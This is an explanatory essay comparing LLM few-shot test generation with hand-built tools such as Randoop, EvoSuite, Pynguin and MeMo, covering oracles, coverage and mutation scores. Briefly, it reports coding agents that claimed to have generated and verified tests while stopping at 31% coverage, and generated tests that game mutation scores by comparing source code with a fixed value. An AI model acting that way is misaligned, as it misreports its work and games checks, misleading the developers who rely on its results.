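# Can few-shot prompting replace hand-built tools for generating software tests, and what follows for evaluating AI systems that write code?

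## Tests, expected results and the tools that generate them

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as intended. Programmers write many tests by hand, usually as unit tests, which are short pieces of code that each exercise one function or class. The work is slow, so researchers have built tools that automate part of it. A hand-built tool consists of program analysis, search and rules that people designed for that single task.

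Programmers can also generate tests by giving a general-purpose large language model a few worked examples and asking for more, a method known as few-shot prompting. Bareiß and d'Amorim (2022), in *Code Generation Tools (Almost) for Free*, reported that this method matched one hand-built tool and outperformed another, which raised the question of whether such tools are still needed. The answer also matters for benchmarks that grade AI-written code by running tests on it, since they can accept incorrect programs if the tests are weak or reject correct ones if the tests are wrong.

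### The two halves of a test

Suppose an online shop keeps each order in a Java object of the class `Basket`. Delivery costs 5 euros, and nothing for orders of 50 euros or more. One method works out the fee:

```java
/** Equivalent to deliveryFee(50).
 *  @return 0 if the total is 50 or more, otherwise 5 */
int deliveryFee() {
    if (total > 50)
        return 0;
    return 5;
}
```

The comment at the top, in a format that Java programmers call Javadoc, gives the rule. The code breaks it in a single case. The comparison should read `>=`, so a customer who spends exactly 50 euros pays for a delivery that ought to be free. A second method, `deliveryFee(int threshold)`, takes the limit for free delivery as an argument and has no fault. A test for the first method could look like this:

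```java
Basket b = new Basket();
b.add(50);
int fee = b.deliveryFee();
assertEquals(0, fee);
```

The first three lines are the test prefix, which sets up an object and calls the code. The last line is the test oracle, which checks whether the behaviour is right. This test fails, as it should, because the method returns 5 instead of 0. It exposes the bug only because the prefix uses the one total at which the code goes wrong and whoever wrote the oracle knew the right answer. With a basket of 20 or 80 euros, a test with a correct oracle would pass.

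A computer can generate millions of shopping baskets, but the correct delivery charge for each has to come from the shop's policy, a comment or somebody's knowledge. The difficulty of determining the correct output for a given input is called the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, points out that large advances in generating inputs have not helped to solve this problem, and that a person has to check each result when no automatic oracle exists. The extreme case is what the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called "non-testable programs", which people write because they do not know the answer.

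Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function from a sequence of inputs and observations to true or false, and the function is partial because it may give no verdict on some inputs. They compare it with a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. An unsound oracle can lead a test suite to accept a wrong program (a false pass), and an incomplete one can lead it to reject a correct program (a false fail).

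### Four oracles for one call

Testers have found several partial ways round the problem. Applied to the 50-euro basket, four of them give these verdicts:

| Oracle | Check | Verdict on the faulty method |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | The call ends without a crash | Pass |
| Regression | `fee == 5`, the value the code returns today | Pass |
| Axiomatic | `fee == (total >= 50 ? 0 : 5)`, for any basket | Fail |
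| Metamorphic | `b.deliveryFee() == b.deliveryFee(50)` | Fail |

An implicit oracle draws on general knowledge, such as the fact that a crash is nearly always an error. Because it needs no specification, it works on almost any program, but it cannot determine whether a delivery should cost 5 euros or be free.

The regression oracle records the program's current behavior as the correct result. This helps if a colleague later changes the 5 to a 50 by accident. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) notes that oracles that treat the code as the authority catch later changes but not bugs that are already there. In the shop's case, the oracle also does some harm, because the test will fail when somebody repairs the method.

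An axiomatic oracle is a statement over variables. *Tratto* (Molinelli, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the concrete check `sum(20,22)==42` with the axiomatic `sum(a,b)==a+b`, which holds for every pair of inputs. One such statement can therefore be used in thousands of generated tests. It exposes the shop's fault if at least one of those tests has a total of exactly 50 and the statement is strong enough. The axiom `fee >= 0`, for example, is true but too weak to expose the fault.

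A metamorphic oracle checks a relation between the results of two calls, so it needs no expected value. Barr and colleagues give the exponential function as an example: multiplying *e*^*a* by *e*^−*a* must give 1, whatever the value of *e*^*a*. For the basket, the first call returns 5 and the second returns 0, so one of them must be wrong. This check finds the fault because somebody wrote the two methods separately. If `deliveryFee()` called `deliveryFee(50)`, the two would share any fault and return the same fee. Some relations also miss the fault. Adding the same two items in the opposite order should leave the fee unchanged, and it does so even in the faulty program, so a test of that relation would pass.

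### Randoop: random calls with feedback

*Feedback-directed Random Test Generation* (Pacheco, Lahiri and colleagues, 2007) introduced Randoop, a tool for Java and .NET that builds test prefixes one call at a time.

1. Randoop picks a public method at random.
2. It finds a value for every parameter. Numbers and characters come from a small pool with entries such as −1, 0 and 1. Objects come from call sequences that Randoop built earlier, with null as a fallback.
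3. It joins those earlier sequences end to end, appends the new call, and discards the result if it already has the same sequence.
4. It runs the new sequence at once and checks a set of contracts after each call. The default contracts hold for nearly any class: an object must equal itself, for instance, and a call that received no null must not end in a null-pointer exception.
5. A sequence that breaks a contract becomes a failing test. The rest become passing tests, and Randoop may build on them in later rounds.

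The feedback comes from filters at the last step. Randoop does not build on a sequence that ended in an exception, or on a value that is null or equal to one it has already made. If `sqrt(-1)` is an illegal call, we learn little from taking the logarithm of its result. This pruning let Randoop test 14 widely used libraries, totaling 780,000 lines of code, and find serious errors that were previously unknown. One error was in Sun's Java development kit, where a set returned false when checked for equality with itself.

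On the shop's code, Randoop would mostly fill baskets with very small amounts. It could still reach 50, because one time in ten it appends a run of up to 100 calls instead of one, and a user can also add 50 to the pool. Even then, Randoop would miss the fault, because none of its default contracts concerns delivery fees, and the sequence would end up among the passing tests.

### EvoSuite and Pynguin: genetic search

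EvoSuite, another Java tool, adds a score that measures how close the search has come to covering the program's branches. Earlier generators searched for a test to reach one branch at a time, which wasted effort on branches that no input can reach. Fraser and Arcuri (2011), in *Evolutionary Generation of Whole Test Suites*, instead evolve entire test suites towards all branches together. Their genetic algorithm starts with random suites and picks the better ones as parents. Crossover swaps test cases between two parents, and mutation adds, deletes or alters tests and the statements within them. The offspring replace their parents if they score better, or if they score the same and are not longer. At the end, EvoSuite removes every statement that doesn't add to coverage.

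The score, or fitness, of a suite *T* is a number to minimise:

fitness(*T*) = (number of methods that *T* never calls) + Σ *d*(*b*, *T*), summed over all branches *b*

The term *d*(*b*, *T*) is 0 if the suite *T* has taken branch *b*. If the suite has evaluated the condition at least twice without taking that branch, *d* is *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the branch distance, which measures how close the suite came to taking the branch. Otherwise *d* is 1. For the condition `total > 50`, a total of 20 gives a distance of 50 − 20 + 1 = 31, so *d* is 31/32, or about 0.97. A total of 45 gives a distance of 6, so *d* is about 0.86. Neither basket gets free delivery, but the search can use the lower *d* to move towards a total that does, whereas random generation has no such guidance.

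Once a suite contains one basket of 20 euros and one of 80, both branches have a distance of 0. Further tests of this method would not improve the suite's score, so nothing steers the search towards 50. EvoSuite may still try 50, because it collects constants from the compiled program and uses them as inputs.

Fraser and Arcuri (2011) describe how EvoSuite chooses its assertions. It makes mutants, which are copies of the program with a small fault inserted, and runs every test on the original and on the mutants. Then it keeps a reduced set of assertions that still distinguishes the mutants from the original. The expected values come from the original, so these are regression oracles, and a test with a 50-euro basket would assert that the fee is 5 because that is what the program returns. Fraser and Arcuri acknowledge this, and they want the suites small so that a developer can read the assertions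 and notice the wrong ones.

Pynguin brings the same approach to Python, where a function often does not declare what types of value it accepts. As Lukasczyk and Fraser (2022) describe in *Pynguin*, the tool first analyses a module and the modules it imports to collect functions, classes and candidate types. It then picks a function to call and works backwards, creating the arguments the call needs and then whatever those arguments need. A search algorithm, DynaMOSA by default, improves the tests' coverage, and a mutation step like EvoSuite's supplies the assertions. On 118 modules, with ten minutes for each run, DynaMOSA reached a mean branch coverage of 68.0%, only 4.4 percentage points above the 63.6% reached by purely random generation. The tool is still in active development, according to *Combining Type Inference and Automated Unit Test Generation for Python* (2025).

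The example output in *Pynguin* illustrates the oracle problem. The function classifies triangles by their three sides. One generated test passes in sides of 4271, 4271 and −3706 and asserts that the answer is "Isosceles triangle". No triangle has a negative side, but the function never checks for one, so its wrong answer became the test's expected result.

### Symbolic execution: solving for inputs

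A third family of tools calculates inputs by symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols in place of numbers. For the basket, the engine gives the total the value *t*. At the `if`, it splits the run into two paths and records the condition for each, *t* > 50 on one and *t* ≤ 50 on the other. Every further condition on a path adds a clause, and the clauses together form the path condition. A constraint solver then searches for numbers that satisfy it, perhaps 51 for the first path and 0 for the second, and each solution becomes the input of a test.

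Symbolic execution is most useful where random inputs have almost no chance of success. In *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016) give the example of a backdoor in a login routine that opens only for very specific inputs. The main drawback is the number of paths through a program, since ten independent `if` statements in a row produce 1,024. Researchers proposed the idea in the 1970s, and *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) attributes its later success to better solvers, known as SMT solvers, and to strategies for limiting complexity. A common variant, dynamic symbolic execution, runs the program on real values and collects the conditions along the way. EvoSuite uses it at intervals during its search.

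Solving a path condition produces an input but not the expected fee. If a programmer adds the axiomatic oracle to the code as a further condition, however, the solver can search for an input that violates it. On the path where the method returns 5, the oracle fails only if *t* ≥ 50, and the path requires *t* ≤ 50, so the only solution is the faulty case, *t* = 50. A hand-built tool with a good oracle can therefore find an input that coverage alone would not lead it to.

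### MeMo and Jdoctor: oracles from documentation

Good oracles have to come from outside the code, and Javadoc comments are an obvious source. *MeMo* (Blasi, Gorla and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that turns sentences in these comments into metamorphic oracles in four stages.

First, a comment processor removes formatting and splits each method's summary into sentences. Second, a finder selects sentences that mention another method and contain one of ten phrases, among them "equivalent", "same as" and "behaves as". Because programmers vary their wording, the finder also accepts sentences, such as "A synonym for add(Edge)", that are close enough in meaning to one of these phrases by a standard measure of text distance. Third, a translator works out which method, class or parameter each name refers to and writes a Java assertion. Last, an executor attaches the assertion to every call of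 the documented method in an existing test suite. Where needed, it makes the second call on a copy of the object so that the check does not disturb the test.

Such rules work well on the shop's comment "Equivalent to deliveryFee(50)". MeMo would, in effect, produce the metamorphic oracle from the table, which would expose the fault in any test with a 50-euro basket. The rules work less well on other comments, such as this description of a Google Web Toolkit method: "Like #endsWithLtr(String, boolean), but assumes str is not HTML". A person can infer that the second argument must be `false`, but MeMo does not, because the comment doesn't state that value.

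Jdoctor, an earlier tool from some of the same researchers, turns structured comment tags, such as `@param` and `@throws`, into preconditions and postconditions, which are axiomatic oracles. It compares the words of a tag with a fixed set of patterns and with names in the code. A rule that links "must not be negative" with `>= 0` would cover only comments phrased that way. Molinelli and colleagues give an example from a charting library, where a comment describes a parameter as "the series index (zero based)". The comment implies `series >= 0`, but none of Jdoctor's patterns fits it, so the tool produces no oracle. Tools of this kind take so much labour because somebody has to add a pattern for each new phrasing.

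### Few-shot prompting

A generative language model continues a text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text or program code, without any particular task in mind. One way to adapt it to a task is fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples. Few-shot prompting leaves the model unchanged. The user puts a few worked examples, typically between one and ten, into the model's input, followed by a new case without its answer, and the model continues the pattern.

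To derive test oracles from documentation, Bareiß and d'Amorim wrote a prompt with four examples, each containing a method's signature, its comment, a sentence of analysis and the resulting equivalence. The prompt ends with the signature and comment of the method in question, and the model completes the rest. This replaces MeMo's list of phrases and its translation rules, but a script still has to extract the comments beforehand and tidy up the output afterwards. In one of their cases, a method's comment describes the result as the Euclidean norm of a vector and as "equivalent to mult(x,x)". The model wrote down that equivalence. The norm is the square root of that product, so the comment contradicts itself, and any oracle derived from it inherits the confusion, whether a rule or a model produces it.

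### How researchers measure tests and oracles

Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that a test suite executes. The body of `deliveryFee()` has three executable lines and two branches. A test with a 20-euro basket runs two of the lines and one branch, so line coverage is 67% and branch coverage is 50%. Adding a test with an 80-euro basket raises both to 100% but does not reveal the fault. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan et al., 2026) describes a similar case, in which a test runs every line of a sorting function but never checks whether the function altered its input.

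The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. For example, five mutants of the fee method could each have one change: `>` becomes `<`, `>` becomes `>=`, 50 becomes 60, `return 0` becomes `return 1`, and `return 5` becomes `return 6`. A suite with a 20-euro basket (expected fee 5) and an 80-euro basket (expected fee 0) fails on the first, fourth and fifth, scoring 3/5, or 60%. Adding a 50-euro basket with the regression oracle `fee == 5` makes the suite also fail on the `>=` mutant, which is the correct program, and raises the score to 80%.

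The validity rate guards against this kind of success by measuring the share of generated tests that pass on a program known to be correct. Two of those three tests pass on the repaired method, so the validity rate is 67%.

Researchers usually evaluate oracles that a tool extracts from documentation with measures from information retrieval. Precision is the share of the tool's output that is correct, and recall is the share of the relations stated in the documentation that the tool finds. If a library's comments state 12 relations, and a tool produces 8 assertions of which 6 are correct, its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/12, or 0.50. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.60, which stays low if either is low.

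Blasi and colleagues checked MeMo in this way against 7,189 sentences that a person had searched by hand for relations. The tool translated 193 relations correctly, got 7 wrong and missed 81. It also produced 11 oracles where the person had found no relation to translate. Of the 211 oracles it produced, 193 were therefore correct (91% precision), and it correctly translated 193 of the 281 documented relations (69% recall).

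## The case that prompting can replace hand-built tools

Hand-built tools usually work for only one programming language. MeMo's phrases and translation rules fit English sentences in Java comments, and a team that wanted the same oracles for Python would have to rewrite much of the tool. The case for prompting starts with this extra work. A company trains a general model once, on code and text in many languages, and anyone can then use it for a new task by writing a prompt and a short script that discards unusable output. Bareiß and d'Amorim call this an "almost-for-free" way of obtaining a tool.

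Advocates also point to information that the older generators ignore. Randoop and EvoSuite work from types, constants and branch conditions, and they have trouble with inputs that must follow a special format. In *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, a review of 178 publications, Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a valid IP address, which a search may need many trials to find. A language model can write one straight away because its training data contains such addresses. It can also use names and comments in the code. The comment on the shop's `deliveryFee()` gives the limit of 50 euros and both possible fees, which is enough to write the prefix and the oracle of a revealing test together.

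A prompt-based tool can also improve without further work, because its owner can swap in a better model when one appears, whereas a hand-built tool like Randoop improves only when somebody works on it. But these advantages don't make the older tools redundant unless prompt-based tools perform as well.

### One model against three tools

Bareiß, Souza, d'Amorim and Pradel ran the first systematic comparison. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on a large set of GitHub projects, against MeMo for generating oracles, Randoop for unit tests, and Major for mutants of Java programs.

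The researchers followed the same three steps for each task. First, they extracted an "instance", the small piece of software that the task concerns, because Codex accepted at most 4,096 tokens and long inputs slowed it down. Then they placed the instance in a prompt, which they describe as perhaps the hardest part of the work to design. Finally, a script used simple text patterns to extract the answer from the model's output and discarded code that did not compile.

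| Task | Hand-built tool | Instance | Worked examples | What the script discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracles from comments | MeMo | A method's signature and whole comment | 4 | Oracles that do not compile |
| Unit tests | Randoop | A public method, with helper methods for building objects | 1 | Tests that do not compile, and duplicates |
| Mutants | Major | One line of code | 4 | Mutants that do not compile |

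The oracle prompt puts its sentence of analysis before the answer because earlier research suggested that models do better when they write out their reasoning first. The researchers took one oracle per method at temperature zero, the setting at which a model's output varies least. The mutation prompt opens with a one-sentence instruction. Its examples show several changes to each line, such as turning a bitwise "and" into an "or", or replacing an expression with 0.

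The prompt for unit tests had room for only one example, which by default was another method from the same class and its test. Each query returned one test, so the researchers sent 100 queries per method, ten at each of ten temperatures from 0.0 to 0.9.

The paper includes one of these prompts in full, for a method that computes quantiles in the numerical library Colt. The example test puts two numbers in an array, finds the maximum and prints it. Codex's answer repeats the setup almost word for word, calls the quantile method and prints the result. Both tests are prefixes with no assertions and only an implicit oracle, so they would pass even if the maximum or the quantile were wrong. Codex did write assertions for some other methods, but the study scored the tests by line coverage, which does not measure them.

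### Equal F1 scores, different errors

For oracles, the researchers used 299 relations that people had extracted by hand from the comments of nine Java projects. Codex reached an F1 score of 0.60 and MeMo 0.59, but their results differed greatly despite the similar scores. We can estimate Codex's counts from the rounded figures. With a recall of 0.47, it found about 141 of the 299 relations. With a precision of 0.82, it produced about 171 oracles, of which about 31 were wrong.

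| | Codex | MeMo |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Recall | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Correct oracles (approx.) | 141 | 161 |
| Wrong oracles (approx.) | 31 | 91 |
| Relations missed (approx.) | 158 | 138 |

MeMo found about 20 more relations than Codex but also produced about 60 more wrong oracles. Codex produced one wrong oracle for every four or five right ones, while MeMo produced more than one for every two. A developer who investigates every failure would probably prefer Codex. A team with some other way to weed out bad oracles might prefer MeMo because it finds more relations.

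The results also varied by library. Codex did much better on Java's standard library, with an F1 of 0.66 to MeMo's 0.52, but MeMo did better on Google's Guava (0.74 to 0.65) and Apache Commons Math (0.73 to 0.67). Both scored zero on two of the nine projects.

MeMo's rules often failed on long or nested code. MeMo wrongly derived that `getSource()` equals `getSnapshot()` from the comment "Calling getSource() is equivalent to calling getSnapshot().getSource()", while Codex got it right. But Codex sometimes produced code with no basis in the comment. One Guava comment defines a finite number as one that is neither infinite nor "not a number", and Codex instead declared Guava's method equivalent to a method of the same name in Java's own library. The prompt also limited Codex's recall because it allowed only one answer per method, and some comments state several relations. Asking for a list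 could fix that.

The counts of inspected oracles do not match the recall figures. Bareiß and d'Amorim report that they inspected nine oracles that Codex found and MeMo missed, and six that MeMo found and Codex missed. If those were all the differences, Codex would have found three more oracles than MeMo. But the recall figures imply that MeMo found between 18 and 24 more than Codex, after allowing for rounding. The inspected cases are therefore useful as examples but not as a count of the differences.

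MeMo's score is harder to explain. Blasi and colleagues had measured its precision at 91% and its recall at 69%, an F1 of about 0.78. The 2022 study used ground truth from the same team but reported scores of 0.64 and 0.54 for MeMo, and it does not explain the drop. Stricter rules for what counts as correct might account for it. Codex matched MeMo's 2022 result, but nobody knows how it would have scored under the rules that gave MeMo 0.78.

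### More coverage from fewer tests

For test generation, the researchers picked 18 methods at random, two from each project. Codex's tests covered 14% of the lines overall and Randoop's covered 10%. These percentages are low because they are measured against much more code than the method under test. For example, coverage for `contains`, a one-line method in Java's standard library, is only 3%. A plain average of the 18 results would instead be 16% for Codex and 12% for Randoop, the same four-point gap.

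Codex achieved this with far fewer tests than Randoop. Only 202 of its 1,800 attempts (11%) passed the filter, while Randoop produced 682 tests that compiled. Codex's tests were also shorter, averaging 11 lines against Randoop's 31. Codex covered more lines than Randoop on 14 methods and the same number on two. It produced no usable test for the remaining two, which therefore count in Randoop's favor. If the two tools were evenly matched, a split as lopsided as 14 to 2 would occur about four times in a thousand, so luck is an unlikely explanation even with so few methods.

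Together, the Codex and Randoop tests covered 16%. The gain from combining them was largest for the quantile method, where Codex covered 29% of the lines, Randoop 26%, and both together 39%. Randoop evidently reached code that Codex missed, so replacing it with Codex would have lost that coverage.

### Mutants outside Major's list

Major applies a fixed list of changes, such as swapping one operator for another, and every mutant it makes compiles. It made 2,810 mutants from 1,194 lines in 32 classes. Codex suggested 2,721, of which about 1,700 (62.5%) compiled. Only 18% of Codex's suggestions were identical to one of Major's.

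Nearly half of Major's mutants replaced an operator, compared with 9% of Codex's, and Codex deleted statements far more often (32% against 5%). About a quarter of Codex's mutants fell outside these standard types. For instance, it changed `Math.min` to `Math.max` and `nanos` to `nanos + 1`, neither of which is on Major's list. Some of its mutants were crude, and seven in a sample of 30 just replaced an expression with null.

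Bareiß and d'Amorim conclude that the two tools complement each other. They sampled 30 of Codex's compilable mutants and judged that 90% changed the program's behaviour, as a mutant should. But they don't report running a test suite against either set of mutants, so the study doesn't show which set better measures a suite's strength. They also didn't use the mutants to score the generated tests, which would have been an obvious check.

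### What the examples and the model's size contributed

The researchers then varied the prompts by removing the examples, removing the task description, or using poor examples. They also repeated the experiments with a smaller version of Codex.

| Prompt or model | Mutants that compile | Oracle F1 | Line coverage of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 62.5% | 0.60 | 14% |
| Description without examples | No usable output | No usable output | 12% |
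| Examples without description | 57.6% | About the same | 9% |
| Poor examples | 64.5% | Lower | 8% |
| Smaller model | 53.8% | 0.58 | 10% |

The figures in the table come from the paper's tables, because the paper's text contradicts them in places and gives the coverage from examples without a description as both 9% and 12%.

Without examples, Codex produced mutants and oracles in inconsistent formats that the script could not read, even after the researchers specified the format. Both tasks therefore needed examples, at least partly to show Codex how to lay out an answer. For unit tests, a description without an example still gave 12%, which beats Randoop. Adding one example from the same class raised the result by two percentage points, while a random example from another project lowered it to 8%, below Randoop.

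For mutants, "poor" meant adding lines such as import statements, with no mutants beneath them, which slightly helped. For oracles, it meant adding comments that state no relation, and the score fell.

With the smaller model, coverage fell to Randoop's level, but the oracles were almost as good. The drop in coverage supports the claim that better models produce better tests without extra engineering, although two sizes of one model are weak evidence of a trend.

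### How much the comparison proves

In the oracle task, Codex replaced only part of MeMo. The researchers used MeMo to select the comments that probably stated a relation and gave Codex only those, so Codex rarely had to recognise that a comment stated no relation. The full collection had 5,000 methods, at least 4,700 of them without a relation. If Codex had produced an oracle for even 2% of those, it would have added about 94 wrong ones, and its precision would have fallen from 0.82 to about 0.53. Nobody measured the true rate, but adding comments without relations lowered F1, which suggests that recognising them is not trivial.

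The study allowed Randoop only 100 candidates per method, to match the 100 queries to Codex. That is one way to make the comparison fair, but it favors Codex, whose candidates take more computation to produce. Randoop generates sequences with little computation and depends on volume. Equal computing time or equal spending would have been just as defensible, and either might have helped Randoop. The study also left out EvoSuite.

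None of the tests had to find a fault. A suite that runs 14% of the lines and checks nothing scores higher on line coverage than one that runs 10% and checks every result.

The nine projects were also public and popular, and Codex was trained on public code. It may therefore have benefited from contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's programs, tests or answers. The paper does not list this possibility among its limitations. Later researchers have tried to rule out contamination by testing models on code written after the models were trained.

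Bareiß and d'Amorim argue that writing a prompt clearly takes less effort than building a program analysis, but they didn't measure the hours spent on either. Their claim is easy to believe because one group covered three tasks in a single study using only prompts and simple scripts. However, someone else had paid to train the model, and Bareiß and d'Amorim say that training a large model of code can cost millions of dollars.

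### Examples chosen for each query

A badly chosen example could cut coverage from 14% to 8%, so it was worth having a method for choosing examples. *Retrieval-Based Prompt Selection for Code-Related Few-Shot Learning* (Nashid, Sintaha and Mesbah, 2023) presents CEDAR, a tool that picks new examples for every query.

They tested it on assertion generation. The input is a Java method and a test for it, with a placeholder where the programmer's assertion used to be, and the task is to restore the assertion. CEDAR works in three steps:

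1. It compares the incomplete test with a pool of 150,523 complete ones. The more successful version uses a standard ranking formula from search engines, BM-25, which rewards shared words and gives rare words more weight.
2. It fills the prompt with as many of the most similar tests as fit, about six on average, each with its assertion.
3. It adds the incomplete test at the end, and Codex writes the missing line.

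Prompting with similar examples reproduced the programmer's assertion exactly in 76.55% of 18,815 test cases. Eight randomly chosen examples gave 50.57%, and 20 gave 49.99%, so for this task the similarity of the examples mattered more than their number. Removing the written instruction made almost no difference.

The earlier results on the same data were 17.66% for ATLAS, a neural network designed for the task, and 57.60% and 68.93% for two versions of the T5 model that other researchers had fine-tuned. Because all three are learned models, CEDAR's result is evidence that prompting can replace task-specific training, but it doesn't show how prompting compares with hand-written rules. CEDAR also needs more data than the term "few-shot" suggests, since its pool of 150,523 tests is the same collection on which ATLAS was trained. A team can add tests to a pool without retraining a model, which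 saves work, but it still needs to have the tests.

The paper's example suggests that some of the gain may come from retrieving similar tests from the same project. The incomplete test and the similar test that CEDAR retrieves both belong to a project called JSoar. Many projects have similar tests to retrieve, but a project with no tests would not get this benefit.

Exact match rejects some correct assertions because their wording differs from the programmer's, so Nashid and colleagues regard 76.55% as a lower bound. However, one of the assertions they would accept is a weaker check than the original, because it requires a comparison to return any value below zero where the programmer required exactly −1. Exact match also compares only text, so it doesn't measure whether an assertion would expose a fault.

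They also argue that Codex had not memorised the answers, because it scored 0% when given no examples. But 14.42% of its answers in that setting matched once the researchers ignored differences such as extra brackets and the order of arguments. Codex probably failed in part because it got the expected format wrong, as it had in the 2022 study. Format errors can hide memorised answers as easily as real skill, so the 0% score does not rule out memorisation.

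CEDAR's second task, repairing faulty JavaScript, suggests that the approach works beyond test generation. With a new template and a new pool of examples, the same method matched the programmer's repair in 51.72% of cases, compared with 49.30% for TFix, a model fine-tuned for the task.

### The case in 2025 and 2026

Prompting has since become the normal way to generate tests with a model. Of the publications that Chu and colleagues reviewed, 92% used or centrally evaluated prompting, compared with 27% for fine-tuning. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 105 papers, sums up the appeal as "remarkable performance" and a large reduction in manual effort.

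The argument that prompting saves effort now often concerns supporting many programming languages. *LSPRAG* (2025) acknowledges that program analysis finds the code a test depends on more precisely, but argues that somebody must build and maintain a complex analyser for each language. It instead uses the Language Server Protocol, a common interface through which code editors look up definitions and references in many languages. This saves the author of a test generator a lot of work, although people still had to write the language servers behind the interface.

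The same qualification applies to TestAgent, a Java test generator. *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) describes it as extendable to other languages with "minimal engineering effort", but the Python version needed a new parser and a redesigned map of the code's parts and their relations. On nine Python modules, that version covered 27% more lines than CoverUp, the strongest existing tool in the comparison, but the researchers had chosen modules on which CoverUp did poorly.

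Some researchers have extended the argument from unit tests to tests of security scanners. One way to test a scanner is to rewrite a program it scans without changing the program's meaning, then check whether the scanner's report changes. Earlier methods used fixed rewriting rules for a single language. *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing* (2026) instead uses a model as a "universal generation and transformation engine" and runs each new variant to discard the invalid ones.

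Better models have also made some of the tooling around the prompt unnecessary. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) ran four tools that support a model with program analysis or coverage feedback, using newer models, and compared them with a plain prompt. The prompt has no examples and only asks for all the tests needed to fully cover a method. The model then gets up to five chances to correct errors. Across 393 Java classes, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, the plain prompt covered 50.0% of lines and had a mutation score of 33.8%. The best results among the four tools were 42.4% and 28.4%. With DeepSeek V3, the plain prompt's results rose to 59.8% and 46.1%, which fits the claim that prompt-based tools improve as models do.

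The four tools are themselves prompt-based, so this result is about how much engineering a model needs. The comparison didn't include EvoSuite or Randoop. The plain prompt also didn't always do best. On a library for the Binance currency exchange, it covered 50% of lines, while CoverUp covered 84%. With GPT-4o-mini, only 53% of the plain prompt's 12,158 tests passed, and the researchers removed the rest before measuring anything. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that wrong oracles are the main reason tests that compile then fail.

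The most striking figures for replacement come from Kammler and Sobania (2026), in *Testuary*. They took 45 files from public Python projects, between 170 and 5,701 lines long, and asked the model DeepSeek V4 Pro to write a complete test suite for each, again without examples. A fixed six-step program then repaired or removed broken tests. After this step, a single suite averaged 94.1% line coverage and a mutation score of 70.4%. Pynguin, with an hour of search per file, averaged 44.4% and 11.7%. Pynguin produced no passing suite in 14% of its runs, which were scored as zero, but excluding those runs would raise its averages only to about 52% and 14%.

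Their full system merges 25 such suites, then has the model work on the remaining gaps over many steps. It reached a mutation score of 98.6% and caught, on average, more than 99.9% of the mutants that Pynguin caught. Dropping Pynguin would therefore lose almost nothing, whereas dropping Randoop in 2022 would have lowered coverage by two percentage points. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing outright replacement.

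Even so, the system depends on tools that people built by hand. It uses one program to measure coverage, another to make mutants and a mathematical solver to remove redundant tests. The model replaced only the generator. During development, Kammler and Sobania also noticed that some generated tests compared the source code itself, or a fingerprint of it, with a fixed value. Such tests fail on every mutant without checking any behaviour, so the repair program needed a rule against them.

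The repair program also deletes failing tests, on the assumption that the code is right, so the remaining assertions are regression oracles. On the shop's code, it would delete a test that expected free delivery at exactly 50 euros. Contamination may also have raised the model's scores, because the projects are public. Kammler and Sobania answer that every model-based method in their comparison used the same model. That is a fair defence of the comparison with other model-based methods, but not of the comparison with Pynguin, which has no training data to benefit from.

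Coding agents, which work on software over many steps by running commands and reading the output, extend the same idea by letting the model decide what to test next. However, they sometimes stop early. *SCATE* (2026) describes "lazy generation", in which agents told to maximise coverage keep to simple methods and straight-line paths. In its example, an agent reported that it had generated and verified the tests, and stopped at 31% branch coverage.

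Results also depend on which hand-built tool the model is compared with. EvoSuite can use the declared types in Java code, but Pynguin tests Python code, which often lacks them. On Java libraries for processing human language, *Enhancing Automated Unit Test Generation for NLP Libraries Using Large Language Models* (2026) found a median branch coverage of 32.6% for a model working alone and 53.3% for EvoSuite.

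## The case for keeping hand-built tools

On the language-processing libraries, EvoSuite also found more inserted faults than the model working alone. *Enhancing Automated Unit Test Generation for NLP Libraries Using Large Language Models* reports median mutation scores of 58% for EvoSuite and 38% for the model. A stronger model might reverse that result, so the case for the older tools also rests on advantages that come from how they work.

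### Guarantees that come from the design

Randoop and EvoSuite look up the classes and methods in a compiled program and call only those, with arguments of the right types, so the tests they assemble should always compile. A language model writes a test as text and may call a method that does not exist. Chu and colleagues report that such unresolved names were the most common compilation error in two evaluations of model-written tests.

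EvoSuite also copies expected values from a run of the program, while a model that cannot run the program has to predict them. This is easy for a delivery fee but hard for a checksum. EvoSuite keeps only assertions that have detected at least one inserted fault.

A third advantage is repeatability. Jdoctor applies fixed rules, so the same comment always gives the same oracle. Randoop and EvoSuite make random choices, but a user can repeat them by fixing the random seed, unless a time limit stops the run at a different point. Users of a hosted model lose this control when the provider changes or withdraws the model. Kammler and Sobania chose DeepSeek V4 Pro partly because its weights are public, which makes their experiment easier to reproduce.

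Average results vary little between runs with either approach. Over Kammler and Sobania's three runs, mean line coverage ranged from 43.6% to 46.0% for Pynguin and from 88.2% to 92.1% for the model-based CoverUp. Repeatability therefore matters mostly to people who need to recreate a particular test suite, for an audit or to investigate a failure.

### Three tools on 136 recent bugs

*Test Wars* (Abdullin, Derakhshanfar and Panichella, 2025) compared EvoSuite with Kex, which uses symbolic execution, and TestSpark, a code-editor plugin that prompts a language model. The researchers had a stake in all three tools because Abdullin had co-written a paper on Kex, Derakhshanfar and Panichella had worked on TestSpark, and Panichella had helped develop DynaMOSA, the search algorithm that EvoSuite used in the study.

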